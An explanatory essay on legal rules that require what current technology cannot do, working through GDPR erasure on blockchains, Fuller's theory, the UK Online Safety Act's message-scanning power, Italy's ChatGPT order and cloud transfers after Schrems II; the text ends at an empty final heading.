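# When legal rules demand what current technology cannot deliver

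## What it means for a law to demand the impossible

Legal rules sometimes require a result that nobody knows how to produce, or that the people who must obey cannot produce with the systems they have. Often this happens by accident, when a legislature writes a rule with one kind of machine in mind and the rule then applies to another. Sometimes the legislature does it deliberately, hoping that industry will invent a way to comply. Either way, regulators, courts and companies have to choose between bending the rule, giving up the technology for that purpose, and keeping the rule in place until engineers can meet it.

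Suppose a company records its customers' names and purchases on a public blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers, in which each new block of entries is cryptographically linked to the one before it. On a large public chain, thousands of machines in many countries hold copies, and nobody controls them all. A former customer asks the company to erase her record. EU law gives her a right to this in many circumstances, and the company normally has a month to tell her what it has done. The company can quickly delete her record from its own customer database, but it can't make the other machines delete their copies of the ledger. If it alters the old entry in its own copy, that copy no longer matches the rest.

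The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree common guidance, writes in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that data on a chain will in most cases stay there, with no practical possibility of deletion. But it adds that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance with GDPR requirements", so the duty to delete still applies.

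### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's general law on personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018, including to organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. In the example, the company is a controller because it chose to put its sales on a chain. Those who run the other machines may also be controllers, depending on how much they decide for themselves.

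Article 17(1), on the right to erasure, requires the controller to erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies, for instance if the data are no longer needed for the purpose for which they were collected, or if the person has withdrawn the consent on which the processing rested. Article 17(3) lists the exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal duties to keep records, public health, and legal claims, but it does not include technical difficulty. The word "impossible" appears in the exception for archives, research and statistics, where it refers to research that erasure would make impossible, not to erasure that is itself impossible.

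Only the second paragraph mentions cost and technology. It requires a controller that has made the data public to also take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data about the request, and lets it take account of available technology and expense. The regulation, which the Polish data protection authority UODO publishes in full, has similar wording elsewhere. A person may have her data sent directly from one controller to another "where technically feasible" (Article 20). A controller that has erased data must inform everyone to whom it disclosed them, unless that "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort" (Article 19). Such phrases are feasibility clauses, which limit a duty to what is technically possible or proportionate.

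The text alone does not settle whether the drafters left such a clause out of Article 17(1) on purpose. They put one in the next paragraph, which suggests the omission was deliberate. But they would probably also have left it out if they had pictured an ordinary database with a delete command.

Article 25 matters just as much for the blockchain case. Under the name "data protection by design", it obliges controllers to build compliance into their systems, both when they choose the means of processing and during the processing itself. *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (Bygrave, 2017) describes this as a duty to integrate core data protection principles into the design and development of systems. Article 25 does have a feasibility clause, which lets controllers weigh the state of the art and the cost of implementation. But a company that cannot erase a record today may have had a good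 alternative when it chose the blockchain, and Article 25 applies to that choice too. The EDPB relied on the same article when it first wrote its sentence about technical impossibility, in a 2024 report on ChatGPT.

### Statute, ruling and guidance

The legal weight of that sentence depends on the kind of document it appears in. The GDPR is a statute, and the European Commission states on its own explanatory pages that only the regulation's text has legal force. The Court of Justice of the European Union gives the binding interpretation of that text. It can therefore overturn a regulator's reading, but only the legislature can rewrite the article.

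The EDPB's guidelines record how the authorities that enforce the GDPR understand it. They are not a statute or a court ruling, and a court may disagree with them. But a company would be unwise to ignore them, because the same authorities handle complaints and can ban processing. The commentary *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR* objects that such guidance works as law in practice but is not subject to direct review by the EU courts.

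The EDPB does issue some binding decisions when national authorities disagree over a case. In February 2026 the Court of Justice changed the position on these decisions by holding that WhatsApp could challenge one directly. eucrim's *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* explains that the Irish authority had no discretion to depart from the EDPB's findings, so those findings already concerned the company. The judgment does not extend to guidelines. The statement that impossibility is no excuse is therefore an influential opinion, and it is still for the Court to decide whether it is right.

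The statute may also change. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed on their position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, with negotiations to follow.

### Five obstacles that share a name

People say "impossible" of at least five different situations, and a sensible response to one can be a poor response to another.

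Some requirements contradict mathematics. For example, a credit-scoring law might require three rates to be equal across groups: the share of people flagged as likely to default who do default, the share of defaulters the lender misses, and the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags. Suppose one group of 100 people has 50 future defaulters and another group of 100 has 20. If the lender catches 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of its flags in each are correct, it meets the first two demands but not the third. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 reliable borrowers. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 80 reliable borrowers. As long as the groups default at different rates, no amount of research funding can produce a score that catches any defaulters and meets all three demands, unless it makes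 no wrong flags.

Other requirements are possible in principle but beyond current technology. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) describes the best-known case, the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which set emission standards that no technology could meet when the act passed. Nothing in physics or logic ruled out a cleaner exhaust. The term "technical infeasibility" fits only these two situations, the contradictory requirement and the missing invention, because in both no available method meets the legal requirement.

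A method can also exist but be very expensive. Under Article 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that obtains data about people from a third party must normally inform each of them. An archive that takes over a collection of old letters could in principle trace every living person named in them, but it would need years and a large staff. The article exempts such an archive if informing people "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort". This distinction is useful because people who claim that compliance is impossible often mean that it is expensive.

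The blockchain record is, on the EDPB's account, a fourth kind of case, in which compliance was possible until a design choice ruled it out. The company could have kept its customers' names in an ordinary database (off-chain) and put on the chain only a reference that becomes meaningless once the database entry is deleted. Because it wrote the names into the ledger itself (on-chain), the only full remedy may be to delete the whole blockchain, as the EDPB points out. Johnson quotes a general form of this problem from David Collingridge's 1980 work on the control of technology. Nobody can foresee the need to change a technology while it is young and easy to change, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

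The last situation differs from the others because an adequate method may exist, but there is no official standard for judging it. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, but the European technical standards meant to make those terms testable have been delayed. A developer might already comply and be unable to show it. The people who can supply the missing standards are mostly not the ones who have to comply with the law.

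### Three responses

*Adjusting the rule* means that a regulator, court or legislature reinterprets, softens, postpones or does not apply the requirement. Interpretation changes what counts as compliance but leaves the text alone. The EDPB does some of this. It says that impossibility is no excuse, but it also advises controllers to make sure they can make on-chain data effectively anonymous when someone requests erasure, because actual deletion may be impracticable. With a feasibility clause, the legislature builds the adjustment into the rule beforehand. Postponement keeps the requirement and moves the date. The GDPR, for example, gave organisations two years from its entry into force to bring existing processing into line.

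Non-enforcement is the hardest form to see. The rule remains law, but the authority opens no cases, and everyone learns that it won't be enforced. This takes little effort and is easy to reverse. It also leaves a careful company worse off than a careless one, and gives the person who asked for erasure no decision to contest.

*Stopping the use* means barring a technology from the regulated purpose if it cannot comply. This is narrower than banning the technology, since the company in the example could still use a blockchain to track shipping containers. The EDPB takes this approach to security, telling controllers not to process personal data with blockchain tools if they cannot reach a level of protection that fits the risk.

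*Forcing the technology* means setting a requirement beyond what existing technology can do, with a deadline, so that industry develops the means to meet it. Such a rule typically specifies the result and lets industry choose the technology, as the Clean Air Act did. Article 17 fits this description badly because it sets no future deadline for developing erasable ledgers. A controller obliged to erase data must already do so "without undue delay".

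In practice, the second and third responses depend on each other. In *Union Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a power company challenged the Clean Air Act because a state could use it to shut down a plant for missing a limit that no feasible commercial technology could meet. The US Supreme Court upheld the act, as Johnson recounts. A technology-forcing rule can do little to compel compliance without some threat of this kind.

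### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether the obstacle is real. Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani, responding to the EDPB's draft of the blockchain guidelines, treat immutability as fundamental to the technology. They argue that nobody can alter or delete data once they are on the chain, and that the EDPB misunderstands how these systems operate when it contemplates deleting an entire chain. In the final guidelines, the EDPB describes changes as technically possible but very hard, because every machine would have to update or delete its copy and agree to the change. Both descriptions are fair for a large public chain that is already running. For a company that has not yet chosen its system, the EDPB's position is stronger, since nobody has to write names into a ledger of this kind. More generally, the people who know most about what is feasible are usually those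 whom the rule would burden, so a regulator has reason both to listen to them and to discount what they say.

Legal pressure may remove an obstacle that is real today. Johnson thinks that carmakers would probably not have tackled emissions without regulation, and that their technology turned out to be changeable in far more ways than the people involved imagined. She also grants that any such judgement depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The Clean Air Act is famous partly because it worked, so it is a risky guide to the average case. Legal pressure cannot remove a mathematical contradiction. When the obstacle is an earlier design choice, pressure can improve the next system while doing nothing for the records already in the old one.

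If the company had encrypted the customer's record before writing it to the chain, it could now destroy the key as a substitute for erasing the record. The entry would remain on thousands of machines, but nobody could read it unless they broke the cipher or the key had leaked. For most of what she fears, that is probably as good as erasure for now. But in practice, substitutes tend to be weaker than promised. For the *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), the EDPB's survey of how organisations handle erasure, 32 authorities collected answers from 764 controllers. Many of these controllers relied on anonymising data instead of deleting it. Several authorities found that some had only masked part of the data or swapped names for codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements. Anyone willing to accept a substitute therefore needs a way to check that it has been properly carried out.

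Finally, someone is worse off while the gap lasts. If the authority adjusts the rule, it is the customer, because their record stays where it is. If the use stops, the company loses its investment and other customers lose a service they may have liked. Under a technology-forcing rule, the firms that must do the research pay first, and they will pass on what they can in prices. If the invention fails to arrive, the choice is again between adjusting the rule and stopping the use, but now after a missed deadline. The GDPR's one tool for the interval is Article 18, under which a controller may in certain cases have to restrict data, keeping them in storage but otherwise hardly using them. The EDPB suggests doing this while a controller is still assessing a request. Restriction works for a database the company controls, but on a public chain the company cannot stop others from reading the entry.

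## The view that the law should ask only for what can be done

The case for adjusting the rule starts from the idea that law is meant to guide what people do. People read a legal rule, work out what it requires, and do it. If nobody can do what it requires, the rule can't guide anyone and can only lead to penalties.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave this view its best-known form in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He tells of a king called Rex who wants to be a great lawgiver and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex cuts the time for answering a royal summons from ten days to ten seconds and makes it a crime to sneeze or faint in his presence. His subjects respond by quoting an old author, who wrote that to command what cannot be done is not to make law; "it is to ..." (quoted in INFLIBNET's *Lon L. Fuller*). Fuller turns the eight failures into eight requirements. Rules must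 be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced. He argues that a system that fails completely on any one of these is not a legal system.

This view rests on the idea that government and citizens have duties to each other. Fuller observes that urging citizens to vote loses its force if they know that nobody will count their ballots. Likewise, a government's promise to judge people by its rules is worthless to them if they cannot follow those rules.

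Gardner (2014), in *Some Rule-of-Law Anxieties about Strict Liability in Private Law*, thinks that a single impossible rule in a system that otherwise works is still law, and criticises Fuller for sometimes suggesting otherwise. He considers such a rule defective because people cannot follow it. So a company that has stored names on a blockchain cannot argue that the GDPR's right to erasure has no legal force. It can only argue that a court should read the right, as far as the text allows, in a way that people can obey.

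### Fuller's qualifications

Fuller accepted that an excessive demand can be justified. A good teacher, he pointed out, often asks more of pupils than she expects them to manage, because the attempt stretches them. But she can praise a pupil who gets halfway. When a legal rule demands too much, an official who finds a breach must either punish someone who did their best, which is unjust, or overlook the breach, which weakens respect for the rule.

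Fuller also had to deal with strict liability, under which people must answer for harm however careful they were. A blasting company, for example, may have to pay for broken windows even if it took every known precaution. He could accept this for defined activities, because the company knows the terms before it starts and can raise its prices or stay out of the business. Strict liability in criminal law troubled him much more.

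Gardner thinks that Fuller was wrong to treat strict liability as a demand for the impossible. The blaster could nearly always have avoided the harm, for example by buying less dynamite, but she had no way of making sure, at the time, that she would avoid it. The company in the blockchain example is in a similar position, though it had better warning. It cannot comply when the request arrives, but it could have complied if it had chosen a different system. If Gardner is right, a claim of impossibility has to cover the whole period in which the firm could have acted differently, which is much harder to show.

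Fuller's last concession is that no sharp line separates the very hard from the impossible. A rule that requires somewhat too much may be harsh, but people can still try to obey it, and beliefs about what is impossible change over time. This concession matters much more for technology than for a theory of law, because most disputes about technology involve requirements that are hard to classify as either, and funding research can make an impossible requirement achievable.

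### No one is bound to the impossible

Lawyers had the principle long before Fuller. The Roman jurist Celsus, who died around the year 130, wrote *impossibilium nulla obligatio est*, "there is no obligation to do the impossible". Common-law lawyers say *lex non cogit ad impossibilia*, "the law does not compel the impossible". Philosophers usually credit Kant with a similar principle, "ought implies can". One argument for it is that it is wrong to blame people for what they cannot control.

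In practice, the maxim helps courts interpret rules and excuse people. A judge who can read a statute in two ways has a reason to prefer the reading that people can obey, and a party to a contract may be excused from it if performance becomes impossible. The maxim is less effective against a clear statute, as litigation over American fuel and firearm mandates illustrates.

The excuse has also long been unavailable to a party whose own choice created the obstacle. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a Canadian company had hired a trawler that needed a government licence to fish with its type of net. The company was running five such boats but received only three licences. It gave them to other boats, then claimed that the hire contract had ended because it could no longer lawfully use the trawler. The Privy Council held the company to the contract because the company itself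 had chosen which boats would go without a licence.

### The practical case

Legislators also have practical reasons to avoid impossible rules. If everyone who uses a technology is breaking the rule, the authority has to choose whom to pursue, and it may choose an unpopular firm or one that was honest about its difficulties. Fuller illustrated the danger with gambling law, where a drafter who can't find words to separate a friendly card game from ruinous betting may ban both and leave the prosecutor to tell them apart. He thought officials already relied heavily on such "selective enforcement" and that more of it would be dangerous.

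Respect for the rest of the law may suffer too. An engineer who learns that everyone ignores one data protection duty will probably take the neighbouring duties less seriously. Competition also rewards the wrong firm. If one company turns down a blockchain project because it could not honour erasure requests, a rival that goes ahead and promises erasure in its privacy notice gets the customers until somebody enforces the rule. Pressure to do the impossible can also lead organisations to pretend to comply, like the controllers in the EDPB's survey who passed off half-masked data as anonymous.

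These practical arguments count against keeping an impossible rule without enforcing it. But an authority could also solve the problem by enforcing the rule strictly and shutting down the services that break it. The arguments therefore support adjusting the rule only if strict enforcement would do more harm than good.

### How the GDPR makes room for the impossible

Legislators often act on this view by adding a feasibility clause when they draft a duty. The GDPR has three relevant ones, and each still requires the controller to do something.

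Article 14(5)(b) spares the archive with the old letters from tracing everyone named in them if doing so "proves impossible or would involve a disproportionate effort". The archive must still take appropriate measures to protect those people's interests, including making the information public, so it would at least have to publish a notice about the collection.

In its 2018 guidelines on transparency, the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, read the word "impossible" strictly. It wrote that there are no degrees of impossibility, so a controller must show what prevents it from informing people and must inform them at once if the obstacle goes away. Disproportionate effort is a matter of weighing, and the regulation's preamble mentions the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place as factors. The drafters avoided Fuller's problem of the blurred line by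 including both tests, because an authority does not have to decide whether a task is truly impossible if the effort is plainly disproportionate.

Article 17(2) requires "reasonable steps, including technical measures", to pass an erasure request to others who hold links or copies, "taking account of available technology and the cost of implementation". The clause contains no exemption, but the duty grows or shrinks with the tools available. A website that could reasonably do little about copies of a photograph ten years ago may have to do more once software for finding copies becomes cheap.

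The duty in Article 19 to notify recipients does not apply where notifying them "proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". For instance, a credit agency to which a lender sent a record may no longer exist. If the customer asks, the lender must still tell her who the recipients were.

All three clauses limit duties to inform somebody, and performing those duties may depend on people whom the controller cannot find or does not control. That may be why the plain duty to erase in Article 17(1) has no such clause, since a controller normally has power over its own records. A defender of the blockchain company could argue that the same reasoning should cover a ledger on other people's machines, though the obvious reply is that the company put the record there. Similar relief takes other forms elsewhere. The UK data protection regulator accepts that some backup data may be put "beyond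 use", and the AI Act limits its duty to mark generated content to what is "technically feasible".

### The UK power to scan private messages

The British Parliament created a power to order the scanning of private messages while ministers accepted that the necessary technology might not exist. Under section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, if the communications regulator Ofcom considers it "necessary and proportionate", it can issue a notice ordering an online service to use accredited technology to find and take down terrorism content shared publicly, and child sexual abuse content shared publicly or privately. Ofcom can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or source technology for dealing with child sexual abuse content.

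On a messaging service without end-to-end encryption, the company can read messages on its servers and compare each image with a database of known abuse images. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles each message using keys that only the participants' devices hold, so the servers pass on data that the company cannot read. To scan the messages, the company would have to give up the encryption or inspect each message before the phone encrypts it.

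Inspection on the phone is called client-side scanning. Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025) describes software on the user's device that checks messages against a database before they are sent and passes on any match for further review. The campaign group argues that the power would fundamentally undermine end-to-end encryption in the UK and breach users' human rights. Supporters of scanning reply that there is no other way to find abuse images on encrypted services (Martin, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, 2026).

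Whether the power demands the impossible depends on what the scanning has to leave intact, so much of the British argument about feasibility was really about how much privacy to give up. Engineers can evidently build some kind of scanner, since Apple announced a client-side system in 2021, though it shelved the system in 2022 after criticism. If end-to-end encryption means that only the participants ever learn anything about a message, a scanner that reports images to an outsider contradicts it, and no research will change that. If encryption only has to protect messages in transit, client-side scanning is possible now, and the open questions are how accurate it is and who might misuse it.

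The messaging service Signal had said that it would leave the UK rather than weaken its encryption. On 6 September 2023, when the Online Safety Bill was close to passing, the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require services to use scanning technology only where this was technically feasible and the technology had been accredited as accurate at detecting only child abuse content. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, denied it and said that the bill had not changed. Its wording had not, but a minister's assurance to Parliament does not bind later governments as the text of an act does.

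The act does contain one firm condition, that a tool must be accredited before Ofcom can order a company to use it. Ofcom's *Consultation* on the power explains that the regulator, or a body it appoints, must judge each tool against minimum standards of accuracy that the government sets. The process has been slow. Ofcom consulted on the standards in December 2024 and delivered its final advice in May 2026, according to its updated implementation plan (Ofcom, 2023). According to Martin, the standards came into force only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools.

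Even with an accredited tool, Ofcom would first have to obtain a report from a skilled person, send the company a warning notice and consider a list of matters in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Ofcom will assess technical feasibility in every case under its guidance of May 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's commentary *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*. So the substance of the 2023 assurance is now in guidance, which Ofcom can revise more easily than Parliament can amend an act.

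In November 2026 Ofcom also finalised separate child safety rules, which will apply from February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Martin reports that large platforms will have to detect abuse images, including new ones, but only in content that users share publicly. Ofcom said that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices", but it did not rule out client-side scanning and left that question to section 121. A company can escape the new rules where they would "materially compromise the security" of its service. This is a fairly demanding version of the view, because high cost or the need for a redesign will not be enough on its own.

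For now, the UK has kept its power to require scanning but does not use it, so users of encrypted services keep their privacy. If the supporters of scanning are right that nothing else works, this leaves the children in the images unprotected.

### Who decides that it cannot be done

A feasibility limit makes a firm's duty depend on facts that the firm knows best and partly controls. The firm may exaggerate how hard it is to comply. Even an honest firm has a reason not to look for better methods, because finding one would increase what the law requires of it.

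Even honest objections are hard to check, because the service itself has most of the evidence. Ofcom's *Annex 7*, a summary of responses to its consultation, records two plausible concerns: that scanning tools might work less well on older phones with little memory, and that outside developers might be unable to test a tool on the service where it would run.

A firm may also have created the obstacle itself. Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023, about six weeks after the Online Safety Act became law. Encryption protects users from criminals and hostile governments, and Meta had announced the plan years earlier, so the change isn't evidence of bad faith. But if infeasibility were always an excuse, any company could avoid a rule by building a product that can't comply with it. The trawler case suggests a stricter test, under which an obstacle the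 firm chose is not an excuse.

Gardner gives another reason for caution, which is that a civil court that spares a defendant leaves the loss with the person who suffered it, whereas nobody else serves the sentence when a criminal court does so. He therefore thinks that courts should apply the standards of the rule of law, including the one against impossible demands, more flexibly in private law. A request for erasure is closer to the civil case, because excusing the company leaves the customer's record in place. The law could follow Gardner's distinction by sparing the company a fine but still making it compensate the customer.

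Defenders of the view can reply that someone other than the firm can judge its claim that it cannot comply. The Online Safety Act provides for this through the skilled person's report and the accreditation system. This helps, but it is easier for an outsider to test an existing method than to establish that nobody could develop one. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom backed accreditation by audit and rejected mandatory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost concerns. An audit may depend heavily on the developer's own records, so the firm can still know more than the outsider assessing it.

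Another reply is to give every exemption an expiry date. Under the Working Party's reading of Article 14, the exemption ends when the obstacle does, but it is up to the controller to notice. A fixed date would make the controller submit new evidence to renew the exemption. The Online Safety Act limits the order rather than the exemption, so a notice to use accredited technology can last no more than 36 months. Expiry dates work only if the authority is willing to refuse a renewal, which may be hard once millions of people use the service.

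The remaining reply is to excuse a failure to achieve the result, but not a failure to try. The EU's Court of Justice takes roughly this approach when a government fails to recover unlawful state aid. It accepts absolute impossibility as a defence, but not from a government that reports difficulties and takes no real steps to get the money back. The best-endeavours order in section 121 applies a similar idea to technology. It also fits Fuller's theory well, because anyone can obey a command to try, and a court can examine budgets, staff and trials without having to punish honest failure.

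Even under a duty to try, a firm can spend money on research that it hopes will fail, and a regulator may struggle to detect this. A duty to try also makes no sense if the requirement contradicts itself. If end-to-end encryption rules out any disclosure to an outsider, Ofcom could keep a messaging company searching for years for a scanner that cannot exist. Ofcom would have to decide what the encryption is supposed to protect before ordering the search.

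## The view that a technology that cannot comply should not be used

On this view, a company that cannot erase a person's data with the technology it has picked should use something else for that purpose or leave the job undone. This is stricter than a duty to try, and it puts the burden on the company. Under a duty to try, the company could keep running its service while it looked for a way to comply, and the people whom the rule protects would bear the risk in the meantime. Medicines law already works roughly like the stricter view. A drug company that cannot show that a new medicine works may not normally sell it, even if nobody can think of a better trial.

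### How the EDPB arrived at its principle

In April 2023 the EDPB set up a taskforce to coordinate the national authorities investigating OpenAI's ChatGPT. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) gave only preliminary views because the investigations were still running. In paragraph 7, the taskforce rejected technical impossibility as a justification for breaking the GDPR, mainly because Article 25 requires data protection by design.

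Two years later the EDPB repeated the principle in paragraph 50 of its blockchain guidelines, with a footnote to paragraph 7, turning a preliminary view about one company into general guidance. The guidelines also state that controllers cannot use their choice of technical infrastructure as an excuse, and that they must comply with the right to erasure "by design". Poland's data protection authority has taken a similar position on backups.

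Article 25 is a slightly odd basis for this view because it has its own feasibility clause. The EDPB's reading can still be defended, since the clause limits which protective measures a controller must build in, while the duty to erase in Article 17(1) applies even when feasible measures are not enough to meet it. But then the strictness comes from Article 17, and Article 25 mostly explains why it is fair to blame the controller.

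### The argument and its weak point

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The GDPR's duties apply to the processing of personal data, whatever technology does the processing.
2. The controller chooses the technology, and Article 25 obliges it to think about those duties when it chooses.
3. A controller that cannot meet a duty with one technology can use another, or not process the data at all.
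4. So the controller always has a way to stay within the law, and it is responsible if it doesn't take it.

This argument is a good answer to Fuller. King Rex's subjects could not opt out of his ten-second summons, but the company with the blockchain must store customers' names where it can delete them only if it stores them at all. Anyone can obey that rule, if necessary by not storing the names. The argument also puts the risk on the party that knew most about the system and stood to gain from it, rather than on the customer, who had no say in where the company kept her record.

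This view depends almost entirely on the claim that the controller has an alternative. For blockchains, the EDPB says that a controller facing risks it cannot reduce "always has the option" of a different kind of chain or another technology. That is convincing for a list of customers and purchases, which an ordinary database handles well. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes a similar case against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions.

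The argument is less convincing for ChatGPT. OpenAI told the Italian authority that it could not exclude personal information from training in advance, because the model needs such information to learn how language works and to understand questions. If that is right, the only alternative to training on personal data was to have no chatbot of this kind. The argument still holds, since OpenAI could have stayed out of the market. But someone now has to weigh the rights of the people in the training data against the value of the service to its users, and the argument doesn't help with that. The EDPB's taskforce wrote the principle for ChatGPT, the harder case, and the EDPB only later applied it to the easier one.

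Some controllers cannot do without the technology. A hospital has to keep patient records, and if no available system met some requirement for them, an order to stop would harm the patients the requirement was supposed to protect. Other controllers chose their system before anyone understood its limits. Article 25 covers them too, because it applies throughout the processing, so continuing to run a system counts as a choice. But by then, giving up the system may be very expensive.

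### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order provisionally barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

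The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the later decision to fine OpenAI, sets out four grounds for that order. The company had not properly informed users or the other people whose data it had collected. It had no legal basis for training its models on that data. ChatGPT sometimes produced false statements about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The service also had no check on users' ages, although it was meant for people over 13.

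Only the complaint about accuracy involved a real technical barrier. A language model produces text by predicting likely continuations, so OpenAI could not look up a false statement about someone and correct it, as it could in a database. Existing technology was enough to provide a privacy notice and ask for a date of birth. Finding a legal basis for the training may be hard, but for legal rather than technical reasons.

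The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked access from Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The two sides met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice about training, let users and non-users object to the training, and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to add an age gate. Two further conditions, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, could be met later.

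The Garante's condition on accuracy was less strict. OpenAI had to let people have false data about them corrected or, "where this is not possible according to state-of-the-art technology", erased. The Garante put this feasibility clause into its terms for lifting the ban a year before the EDPB's taskforce rejected impossibility as an excuse.

ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, Chan (2023) reported that day in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*. OpenAI had published a policy on training, linked to it where people sign up, and added a form for objections and erasure requests. It now asked new users for their date of birth and also extended changes to the rest of Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The ban probably ended within a month because the conditions with an April deadline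 were easy to meet, since none of them required OpenAI to retrain a model.

OpenAI replied in April that it was still researching how to correct errors about people. It later explained that it tries to fix an error with further training and, if that fails, blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's answers. For erasure, it filters the data out of answers and leaves them out of the training of future models. The Garante described the measures on accuracy as partial.

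The Garante objected strongly to the campaign because OpenAI had placed newspaper notices and arranged an interview with its chief technology officer without first agreeing the content with the regulator. On age verification, OpenAI pointed out that Europe had no shared position, and in September 2023 it chose an outside company, Yoti, to do the checks. The Garante did not accept the lack of a standard as an excuse for launching without any checks. It believed OpenAI still had to make a reasonable effort with the technology available. This is a milder requirement than the EDPB's principle, because a reasonable effort is always possible.

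In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began processing, and had fallen short on transparency, age checks and the earlier campaign. The findings did not cover accuracy. The Garante had kept only the infringements it regarded as finished and sent the rest to Ireland, apparently including the one about accuracy. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU base leads on cross-border cases, and the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024.

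On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court of first instance, annulled the whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland once the subsidiary had that status. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the reasoning unpersuasive. They doubt that the Irish authority can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, which would leave no authority able to do so.

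The Garante's ban on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, has lasted much longer. In early 2025, a few days after millions of people had downloaded the chatbot, the Garante restricted the two companies behind it from processing Italian users' data. Garante (2026) lists this among its main interventions of the year. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in March 2026 and attributes this to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR. Compliance was probably no harder for DeepSeek than for OpenAI, but DeepSeek was less willing to negotiate.

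### Cloud services after Schrems II

The EDPB came closest to declaring a whole class of everyday technology unusable when it issued guidance on cloud services. The GDPR allows companies to send personal data outside the EU only if the data stay properly protected. In July 2020, in *Schrems II*, the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, which thousands of companies had used to send data to the United States. The Court found that US surveillance law went beyond what was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective remedy. Companies could still use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms approved by the European Commission. But these contracts do not bind intelligence agencies, so where the clauses were not enough, companies had to add safeguards or stop the transfers.

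In its Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021, the EDPB worked through examples of such safeguards. A European company could store an encrypted backup with a US provider if it kept the keys itself, because the provider would have nothing readable to hand over. But many cloud services, such as payroll software, need to process unencrypted data. For these services, where US surveillance powers reached the data in practice, the EDPB said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure". A company in that position had to avoid, suspend or end the transfer.

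This was a genuine case of technical infeasibility. Cryptographers could compute on encrypted data, but far too slowly for ordinary business software. The EDPB did not rule out better methods in the future, and its blockchain guidelines still refer controllers to the same recommendations.

Most companies kept their US providers. They signed the new contractual clauses that the Commission issued in June 2021 and wrote assessments concluding that the risk was small. The EDPB's final text had made this easier by allowing a company to go ahead without extra safeguards if it had no reason to believe that the problematic laws would be applied in practice to its data, and could document why. Some providers redesigned their services. Microsoft promised in May 2021 to store and process its European business customers' data inside the EU, and finished the project in early 2025. That reduces transfers,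 but Microsoft remains a US company that US authorities can order to produce data.

Enforcement reached only a few companies. Schrems's organisation, noyb, filed 101 complaints about websites that used Google Analytics or a Facebook login tool. Between December 2021 and June 2022, the Austrian, French and Italian authorities each found that a website's use of Google Analytics broke the transfer rules. Google's encryption was not enough to comply, because Google held the keys. In May 2023, the Irish authority fined Meta 1.2 billion euros and gave it five months to suspend Facebook's transfers to the United States.

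Meta never had to suspend its data transfers to the United States. In October 2022 President Biden had signed an order that limited US surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created a new body to review Europeans' complaints. On 10 July 2023 the Commission found these changes adequate and approved the Data Privacy Framework, the successor to Privacy Shield. Cloud payroll software still had to read salaries, but US law had changed, and so had the EU's assessment of it. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new framework. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both of the framework's predecessors.

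### What bans cost and what threats achieve

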